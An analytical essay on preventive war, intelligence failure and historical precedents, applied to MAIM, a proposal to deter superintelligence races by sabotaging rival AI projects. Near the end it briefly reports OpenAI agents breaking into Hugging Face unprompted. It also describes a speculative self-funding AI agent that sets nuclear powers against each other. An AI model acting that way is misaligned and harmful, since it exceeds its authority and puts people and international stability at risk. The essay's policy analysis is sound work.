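In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on Iraq. Inspectors then had less than four months in the country before the invasion. Afterwards the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched sites, read captured documents and questioned officials. Its head, Charles Duelfer, reported in 2004.

| Subject | American estimate, October 2002 | UN inspectors, by March 2003 | Post-war investigators |
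|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Restarted; a bomb probable within the decade | No evidence of a revival after visits to 141 sites | Ended in 1991, and the ability to restart it had decayed |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges | Probably for artillery rockets | For rockets |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | A few empty warheads and no stockpile | Stockpile destroyed in 1991; only old leftovers remained |
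| Biological weapons | Larger programme than before the Gulf War, with mobile laboratories | No sign of the laboratories, but old anthrax unaccounted for | No stockpile and no mobile laboratories |
| Missiles | Up to a few dozen hidden Scuds | No Scuds, but a newer missile exceeded the permitted range | No Scuds left; work on longer-range missiles |

The inspectors did well. They found the one serious violation in the table, the newer missile, and were destroying those missiles when the invasion began. But they could not account for all the anthrax Iraq had once made, and their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months.

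The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. American intelligence officers had not questioned him themselves before the war, and he later admitted that he had invented the story. British intelligence had a source who described poison gas in spherical glass containers. Robert Jervis notes in *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017) that British officers found this account credible even though they noticed the containers' resemblance to a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

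### Why Saddam Hussein kept others guessing

Saddam Hussein wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, which required showing that Iraq had disarmed. But he also wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have chemical weapons. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had feared Iran more than the United States. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he hoped to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended, so even knowing his ambitions accurately would have been cause for alarm.

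Iraq cooperated much more in the last months before the war, but by then its attempts to comply could look like cheating. In February 2003 Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted message in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove a reference to nerve agents from radio instructions. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi records for the US military, later concluded that the officers had been trying to comply by removing traces of the old programme.

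Confessing was also risky. An honest account would have revealed a decade of lies, and Iraq had no assurance that anyone would reward its honesty. Jervis notes that Britain and the United States made no serious effort to convince Saddam that he would survive if he disarmed. Both governments assumed he would never disarm, and neither seems to have considered how to deal with an Iraq that had given up its weapons but kept Saddam.

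### How the agencies went wrong

Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the conclusion about Iraq was reasonable but much too confident. Saddam had built such weapons before, had used them, and was behaving as though he had something to hide. Good analysts might still have judged that he probably had some, but they should also have said how little direct evidence they had and how much they were relying on his past behaviour.

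After 1991, analysts knew that Iraq could hide a large weapons programme, so they treated a lack of evidence as a sign of good hiding. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst is 70% sure Iraq has banned weapons, and inspectors have found none by March. If the analyst thinks the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding any weapons that existed, the analyst's confidence should fall to about 54%. If the analyst thinks they had an 80% chance, it should fall to about 32%. But an analyst who is convinced that Iraq can hide anything will put that chance near zero and stay close to 70% sure, however many sites the inspectors visit.

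Jervis accepts that further inspections could never have proved that Iraq had disarmed, so they could not have brought the figure to zero either. This is a problem for anyone who wants certainty before deciding against an attack. But in the worked example of a rising rival, the more damaging of the two worthwhile wars made sense only above 67%, so an analyst who began at 70% would have turned against it under either assumption about competent inspectors.

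Jervis found it puzzling that neither American nor British intelligence agencies reconsidered in the final month before the war, when Iraq was cooperating and inspectors were finding nothing. He conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers realised the war would happen whatever they wrote, and more or less stopped doing serious work on the question. He is less sure that this applies to Britain.

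FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes a long dispute over whether the intelligence agencies exaggerated the threat from Iraq or the White House pressed them to. In 2005 a presidential commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the estimates, though it accepted that the atmosphere did not encourage doubt. The agencies correctly judged that Saddam's links to terrorists were minimal and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after he fell, although the White House would have preferred other conclusions. These warnings, Jervis points out, made no difference to the leaders of either country, so better intelligence would not have been enough.

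Leaders have reasons to want more certainty than the evidence supports. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* relays Jervis's view that presidents need intelligence to sell their policies, and that they sleep more easily when one choice looks clearly best. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that such false precision can make war more likely. He expects false precision most often when leaders have no combat experience, or when the officials who run diplomacy have no part in making the estimates. Iraq fits only partly, because the State Department's intelligence bureau did take part. It recorded its doubt that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but the doubt had little influence.

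### Why hidden arming can cause mistaken wars

Even a government that weighed its evidence perfectly might attack an innocent country. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain why in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, whereas earlier theories often treated shifts in power as something that simply happens, for example because one economy grows faster. If a rival could always see a state's decision to arm, its threat of war would deter the state from arming, and there would be no new weapon and no war.

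If a decision to build a weapon is hard to detect, a weaker state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only when it is too late for a stronger rival to object. The rival knows this, but if it never attacks without proof, building in secret is worthwhile. If it always attacks, nobody would spend money on a weapon they could never finish, and the attacks would be pointless. Neither policy can last, so the weaker state sometimes builds and the stronger state sometimes attacks without proof.

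The worked example of a rising rival can show how often such attacks hit a state that is not building. In equilibrium, the weaker state builds just often enough that the stronger state, having seen no evidence of building, does equally well by attacking or waiting. This happens when the chance that the weaker state is building equals the threshold for war.

| Expected losses from war now | Chance that the target is building, when there is no proof | Share of attacks without proof that hit an innocent state |
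|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |

States attack by mistake more often when they have less to lose from war. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. This is a problem for supporters of sabotage, who favor starting with hacking because the attacker has little to lose. In the same example, covert sabotage with an even chance of success also had a threshold of 17%. If rivals followed this logic, most of the projects they sabotaged without proof would be harmless.

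Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The theory explains well why a powerful country might attack a much weaker one on ambiguous evidence, but it explains less well why the United States and Britain ignored new evidence from inspectors, since it assumes that governments use everything they know. It also suggests that openness would prevent such wars, although Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections shows why a frightened state may refuse to be open.

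### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Some parts of an AI project are as visible as a missile base, and others are as easy to hide as a bioweapons laboratory. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they need power lines, substations and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of big American sites. Outsiders can see much less of what happens on the chips.

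| What a rival wants to know | What it can observe | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centres | Buildings, power supply, cooling | Whether the chips are doing research or serving customers |
| Number of chips | Sales figures and some shipments | How many are smuggled or hidden |
| Quality of algorithms | Published papers and released models | Whatever the developer keeps secret |
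| Best internal model | Leaks and hints from staff | How far it is ahead of the public models |
| How much research AI does by itself | Company statements and outside assessments | Whether people still make the important decisions |

The last row matters most for MAIM, whose main redline is fully automated AI research. A company could cross it without any new construction, perhaps only by changing who approves the experiments.

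Spies can provide some of this information. American AI companies have had weak security, and many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to examine. Delaney thinks China would probably notice a US project that took months or years to reach superintelligence. But he adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of model can reach it. Those people could have excellent information about an American project and still be surprised by what it led to, much as American analysts knew about calutrons but did not expect Iraq to use them.

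### Arnold's objection to MAIM

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case that this undermines MAIM, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new kind of model and learn of it only once China was dominant.

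Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much;
- a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it and officials can agree on a response;
- many companies at many sites are working on advanced AI, so there is a great deal to watch;
- the spying needed to monitor a rival also helps to steal its methods, and may itself provoke a crisis.

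His main example of surprise is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It performed well for its cost, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. But R1 is weaker evidence of hidden progress than it looks, because DeepSeek had released a preview two months earlier and published a detailed paper on the underlying model in December. Officials failed to appreciate public information, which is a different problem, though perhaps no easier to fix.

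Arnold also describes how fear could reinforce itself, with each side suspecting that the other was about to attack its project and deciding to attack first. Waiting for better evidence would seem too dangerous if being late meant permanent domination. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly objects that the proposed redlines are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that these dangers come from racing to build superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Rivals in an unregulated race would be just as ignorant and frightened, and would have no agreed steps between doing nothing and going to war. Under MAIM, rivals would at least talk about redlines and check each other's data centres.

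MAIM's defenders are right that abandoning it would not improve anyone's intelligence on rivals. But a false alarm does more damage if governments have prepared to act on it. A country that wrongly believes its rival is close to superintelligence may waste money on speeding up its own research or defending its power grid, and under MAIM it may also attack. The defenders' argument therefore depends on talks and inspections starting before sabotage does, and most inspection methods are still at an early stage.

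### How hard AI is to measure from the inside

Foreign intelligence agencies would be trying to judge AI capabilities that developers themselves struggle to measure. The evaluation group METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder ones. It also warned that such abilities were getting harder to measure.

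One reason is cost, since measuring how long a task takes people requires paying skilled people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two experts try each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

The resulting numbers are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon reported as 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR can therefore be fairly confident about the speed of improvement but much less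 confident about the level reached, and a redline depends on the level.

Models also improve unevenly. METR asked some models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who looked only at coding scores might think AI was close to running a research laboratory. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

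Outsiders can also underestimate a developer's progress by looking only at its released models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models the company had kept for internal use.

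METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It saw internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Over a year, that range runs from about 16 months of progress at the old rate to three years' worth.

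The estimate changed some forecasts within a few days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Before METR's report, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. A similar assessment could alarm a rival government just as quickly.

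In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. So neither Anthropic nor an evaluator with access to its private data could be sure whether the models had crossed the company's own threshold.

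Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. A foreign agency would have a strong reason to steal the full version. If it succeeded, it would learn more than the public did, but METR wrote that much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

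## Whether preventive action risks war between nuclear powers

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when foreign aircraft bombed their nuclear sites. The United States and China could each respond to an attack on an AI project by launching hundreds of nuclear warheads. The closest precedents for such an attack are mostly ones that governments considered and decided against.

### American proposals to attack the Soviet Union

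From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some people wanted to exploit this monopoly before it ended. Bertrand Russell usually proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war, although Hendrycks and colleagues cite him as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (Blitz, 2002) recounts that in October 1945 Russell wanted the United States to lead a new international confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If Stalin refused after time to think it over, Russell held, war would be justified, and "A casus belli would not be difficult to find." He later attached the same threat to the Baruch Plan.

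Perkins (1994) summarizes Russell's position as war unless the Soviets accepted international controls. He thinks Russell's public statements usually assumed the Soviets would accept, although Russell expected them to refuse in a 1948 letter. Some listeners missed the condition. Nigel Lawson, a future British chancellor who heard Russell speak at Westminster School in November 1948, remembered a plain call for a nuclear strike. Russell himself eventually stopped insisting that his support for war had been conditional. When a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war against communism, he replied, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

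Russell's conditional threat resembles MAIM more than an outright call for war would, because MAIM's supporters also hope the threat will make an attack unnecessary. In both cases, if the rival refuses to comply, the government that made the threat has to attack or back down.

The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly supported a preventive attack on the Soviet Union without conditions. *Life* magazine printed his best-known remark in February 1957, just after his death: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Later books take the quotation from that article, so its exact wording depends on one journalist.

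Some officials said similar things after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) reported that Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had suggested starting a war for the sake of peace, and that the Air Force had suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for saying he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The magazine accepted that American superiority would never be greater. But it pointed out that Anderson could bomb only the factories and would miss the finished bombs, which it estimated at 10 to 60. Meanwhile, the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1950 at about five bombs, so Americans overestimated the danger to their own cities.

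The Truman administration rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a central statement of American Cold War strategy drafted in April 1950, expressed doubt that bombing would force the Soviet Union to surrender. It also said a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home and would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards.

President Eisenhower was less certain at first, and wondered in a 1953 memo whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. The next year a military study group suggested provoking one. According to Vermont Public's *Preempt or Prevent*, the army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, told Eisenhower this was "contrary to every principle upon which our Nation had been founded". Eisenhower rejected the proposal. He asked senior officers what they would do after victory with a ruined, starving territory that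 stretched from Germany to the Pacific. The Bush administration gave much less thought to a similar question before it invaded Iraq.

Eisenhower's government kept the option of pre-emption. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, could plan to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was beginning. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would need a month to assemble and deliver its weapons. Missiles later cut the warning time to minutes, which made a false alarm much more dangerous.

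The Soviet bomb probably made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, although he had other reasons. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had about 40,000 warheads. But the nuclear war that Russell and von Neumann feared did not happen.

### American planning against China's bomb

The same argument returned in Washington as China approached its first nuclear test. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy was among those most interested in acting. In July 1963 he told his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would move against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had meanwhile listed options from sabotage and a blockade to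 air strikes, including one with a nuclear weapon.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the best case against attacking China's nuclear programme. He argued in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify a dangerous attack, because China's leaders would know that the United States could destroy them. An attack would also only delay the programme. On 15 September, a month before China tested a bomb, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather allow a test than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone.

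American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but debris from China's first nuclear test showed that the bomb used enriched uranium. An attack on suspected plutonium plants could therefore have started a war without stopping the test.

Robert Johnson's forecast proved largely accurate. China kept a fairly small arsenal for decades and promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. However, the Chinese test strengthened Indian supporters of building a bomb, and India's 1974 test gave Pakistan another reason to build one.

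### Soviet threats against China

By 1969 China and the Soviet Union were enemies. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and the fighting killed dozens of Soviet soldiers. On 18 August a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear attack, while other commanders feared an endless war with a country of China's size. Nixon privately told his officials that it would be against American interests if China were "smashed".

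China agreed to talks on the border, so the threats may have achieved something. But Chinese leaders suspected that the Soviet negotiators' arrival in October would be cover for a surprise attack. Most of the leaders left Beijing, and the army put its forces, including its few nuclear missiles, on alert. The talks continued for years without settling the border. Fear of a Soviet attack also helped push China towards the United States, which Moscow badly wanted to avoid.

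Some strategists cite 1969 as evidence that the side with many more nuclear weapons can make the other give way. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) disagrees, arguing that leaders in nuclear crises found superiority irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst. This may go slightly too far for 1969, since China probably would not have come to the talks so soon without the threats. But China did not give up its nuclear programme, and MAIM would demand that kind of concession.

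### The plan to strike North Korea

In spring 1994 North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. US Defense Secretary William Perry had a plan drawn up to destroy the site with conventional weapons. The Pentagon was confident that the raid itself would succeed, but much less confident about what North Korea would do next. North Korea had thousands of guns and rockets near the border, many of them in range of Seoul.

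The journalist Don Oberdorfer reported that military planners expected a new Korean war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. In the worked example of a rising rival, losses that large make war a mistake even if the rival is certainly building a bomb. Perry did not recommend the raid, and President Clinton prepared sanctions and reinforcements, which could also have provoked a war. On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing the reinforcements, former President Jimmy Carter phoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme.

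The resulting Agreed Framework stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. Then the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. It now has dozens of warheads, and missiles that can probably reach the United States. Restraint looks worse in hindsight here than in the other three cases, though Seoul has also been spared a war for more than thirty years.

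The four targets had very different means of hitting back.

| Target | Nuclear weapons at the time | Other means of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1950 | About five, by later estimates | An army that could overrun Western Europe |
| China, 1964 | None until October | Attacks on American allies and forces in Asia |
| China, 1969 | Perhaps 50, few of them on missiles | A long land war against the Soviet Union |
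| North Korea, 1994 | None, or one or two | Artillery in range of Seoul |

Conventional retaliation was enough to deter an attack in some of these cases. A government thinking about sabotaging Chinese or American AI would have to consider that kind of retaliation, along with cyberattacks, trade embargoes and a nuclear arsenal far larger than any in the table.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and invade. Kennedy considered an air strike, but the general who would have commanded it told him it would destroy at most 90% of the missiles the United States knew about. Kennedy instead ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the weapons. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October.

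Coercion worked in the Cuban missile crisis, but the settlement was also partly a trade. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Kennedy's advisers concealed this second promise for years, and one of them publicly confirmed it only in 1989. Americans who thought firmness alone had won could easily draw the wrong lesson for the next crisis.

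American officials also did not know how much danger they were in. They thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, who had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons and might have used them against an invasion. On 27 October, Soviet officers shot down an American plane over Cuba without Moscow's approval. Another American plane strayed over Siberia the same day.

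That evening American destroyers were trying to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface by dropping small practice charges around it. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal to surface, but Soviet submarine commanders later said it never reached them. An officer aboard B-59 recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other witnesses disagree about how close he came to firing. Preble and Ruiz point out that no head of state controlled what happened in such moments.

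In June 1963, Kennedy warned that nuclear powers must not force an opponent into "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". The diplomat George Kennan had given similar advice in 1947, when he proposed containing the Soviet Union patiently, without threats that would leave it unable to back down. A public demand that China shut down its leading AI project could force it into the choice Kennedy described.

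A deal to remove the missiles from Cuba was also easier to verify than a deal to abandon an AI project would be. Soviet crews carried the missiles home on the decks of ships, where American pilots could count them. A government that agreed to abandon an AI model could keep a copy of the weights without anyone else finding it.

### How much the absence of nuclear war proves

Restraint looks wise in these cases partly because no nuclear war followed. If one had, historians would probably consider the decision to let the Soviet Union build a bomb a terrible mistake. Judging a risk only by the cases that turned out well is a form of survivorship bias.

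The United States has faced a nuclear-armed rival in Moscow for 77 years, first the Soviet Union and then, since 1991, Russia, which inherited its weapons. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, there would have been only about a 2% chance of getting this far without one, so people who thought war was practically certain were probably wrong. But if the chance had been 1% a year, there would still have been about a 46% chance of no war, so the record doesn't show that the risk was low.

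A 1% yearly risk also adds up to slightly more than even odds of war over the whole period, which is the best argument for von Neumann's position. That risk would justify an attack only if the attack removed the danger for good and did less harm than leaving it in place. The United States could hardly have stopped the Soviet Union from rebuilding without occupying it, and an atomic attack would have started the nuclear war he wanted to avoid.

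Both risks are harder to estimate for AI. Supporters of sabotage expect that a rival with superintelligence would dominate or destroy everyone else, so they may not be reassured that nuclear rivals learned to live with each other. On that view, the danger is also more like a single event that a country cannot recover from than a small yearly risk.

### Whether attacks on AI projects could stay limited

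MAIM depends on both sides treating sabotage as a limited act. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the objection that he, Rehman and another RAND colleague made in 2025. They expected that rivals who could not see each other's progress clearly would end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

His most useful point is that MAIM gives both sides a reason to hurry, which mutual assured destruction did not. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could escape retaliation by attacking first, so both could wait. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose everything, while a developer that finishes quickly enough may become able to stop the attack.

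Mazarr also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is convincing for an attack on a whole AI industry, but less so for an attack on the handful of sites where a company might train its best model. But even a small open attack could be mistaken for a nuclear one. China would probably need long-range missiles to strike data centres in Virginia or Texas, and American officers tracking a missile on radar could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear.

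Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race, rather than MAIM, for the risk of war. Their example is Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Small acts of sabotage could reduce the risk of such a war by showing a rival that it had gone too far while there was still time to stop.

This reply does not show that a standing threat of sabotage makes the race safer, and the history gives reason to doubt that it does. The United States dropped charges around the submarine B-59 as a carefully limited signal and had tried to explain the signal beforehand, but the captain may still have taken the charges for the start of a war.

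Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its data centres and wider society harder to cripple. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Protecting AI projects in this way is nearly the opposite of the advice to leave them somewhat exposed so that rivals feel safe.

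The promise has a precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including after they bombed each other's territory in 2019. But by then neither expected the other's programme to give it permanent control of the region. Mazarr's proposal makes most sense if AI also develops gradually and unevenly, without one country suddenly pulling decisively ahead. Forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 have less reason to count on that. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might still attack, whether or not they were right.

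### Covert sabotage and open attack

Secrecy can help keep fighting limited, even between nuclear powers. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew fighters with Chinese or North Korean markings and shot at American aircraft. American officials knew, but said nothing in public. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that both governments kept quiet because acknowledging the fighting openly would have increased the pressure to widen the war. Stuxnet also didn't immediately lead to war, although Iran was in no position to start one with the United States.

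This is good evidence that China or the United States could sometimes absorb covert sabotage without a major response. Either would find it much harder to ignore missiles that killed its citizens on its own soil. Sabotage by hackers could still cause a crisis if it spread to a hospital or a power station, or if the victim thought it was the first stage of a larger attack.

Secrecy makes sabotage less useful as a warning, because an engineer who finds a corrupted training run may blame a software fault. If the saboteur privately tells the victim what it did, the warning is clear, but the victim's leaders then have to decide whether to retaliate. They may find it easier to hold back if the public doesn't know.

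The victim might also blame the wrong country. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) describes how an AI agent that paid for its own computing could set two nuclear powers against each other, perhaps by attacking one and making the other look responsible. Even if investigators found the agent, a frightened government might think its rival controlled it. This is speculative, and no such agent is known to have caused a crisis between states. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so a government investigating an attack on an AI company can no longer assume that a person ordered it.

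Leaders tend to be more aggressive when they are unsure how soon a rival will become dominant, but they tend to hold back when they doubt an attack would work. The 90% estimate discouraged Kennedy from striking for this reason. A Modern War Institute essay on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence suggests that AI-made decoys and deception could likewise discourage a first strike by making the attacker less sure of destroying its targets.

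### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces in the Middle East had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war".

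The reporting shows that a false report got as far as military preparations, but nobody boarded the ship, and nobody knows how China would have responded. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the incident as one that could have led to human extinction, which is a stronger claim than the reporting supports.

An earlier case suggests that war was unlikely. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. Inspectors found none of the ingredients. China was furious and did not get the apology it demanded, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. A forced boarding would have been more dangerous, especially if Chinese sailors had died.

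The 2026 incident is relevant to MAIM because officials considered preventive action against a nuclear power on the basis of a mistake, although the target was not an AI project. They caught the error before acting. If they had missed it, a boarding party could still have discovered it by opening the containers. After a missile strike on a data centre, there might be little left to inspect, and China would already be deciding how to respond.

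## How far past cases can guide policy on a new technology

A historical analogy is an inference that a present case will go as a past one did because the two are alike in some respects. Most analogies in the debate over AI and force come from nuclear weapons. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended pursuing advanced AI through something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). A few months later, the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Critics think the comparison misleads governments about what AI is and how they can control it.

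### The case against the nuclear analogy

AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology that people can use across the whole economy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn start from this contrast with nuclear technology in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Most countries could therefore accept tight limits on nuclear technology without losing much, but few would accept similar limits on a technology they expected to use in their banks, hospitals and armies.

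Horowitz and Kahn also describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that others can't do without. They think AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of them.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, earlier emphasised who builds AI and how it spreads. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. A government that shares nuclear technology must move reactors, fuel or scientists across a border, where other countries may notice. But once a company publishes a model, anyone can copy it and cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards. Gibbons quotes two other experts who also see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful tool that its users can improve.

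Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Private companies also did much of the work of the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the project's plutonium reactors under a government contract. A government that feared losing an AI race could take similar control of its own AI companies. Companies also choose whether to release their models publicly, and supporters of MAIM worry most about models that a developer would keep to itself.

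Klyman and Piliero also overstate the contrast when they write that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use. Iran's enrichment plants could serve either purpose, which is why governments spent more than twenty years arguing about them.

The most important disagreement is about whether AI will give its owner a sudden advantage. Horowitz and Kahn call the value of nuclear weapons binary, because even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Their claim about nuclear weapons is too simple, since Soviet officials considered attacking China in 1969 even though it already had its first bombs. But their claim about AI matters a great deal for anyone considering a strike.

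*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a country that is permanently behind in AI and can either attack the leader's AI or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the lagging country loses by attacking and can tolerate the result of waiting. If the leader would quickly gain a decisive advantage, the lagging country has a much stronger reason to attack first. Experts still consider both scenarios possible.

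Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give a lasting advantage to whoever builds it first, although they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Their essay is therefore a good argument against applying nuclear rules to today's AI products, but a much weaker one against MAIM, whose supporters expect the sudden advantage that Horowitz and Kahn doubt.

Many critics are responding to a different proposal, an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejected that idea soon after the head of OpenAI and others began promoting it. Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy bodies that set shared standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before any attempt at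 an international system.

Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting what countries do with a technology when nobody can stop them from having it. For example, in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could similarly warn each other of AI accidents or large training runs. They also cite a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. That precedent is less encouraging, since by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise. Because these critics also argue from history, their precedents need the same scrutiny as the nuclear ones.

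### What an analogy can do without a close match

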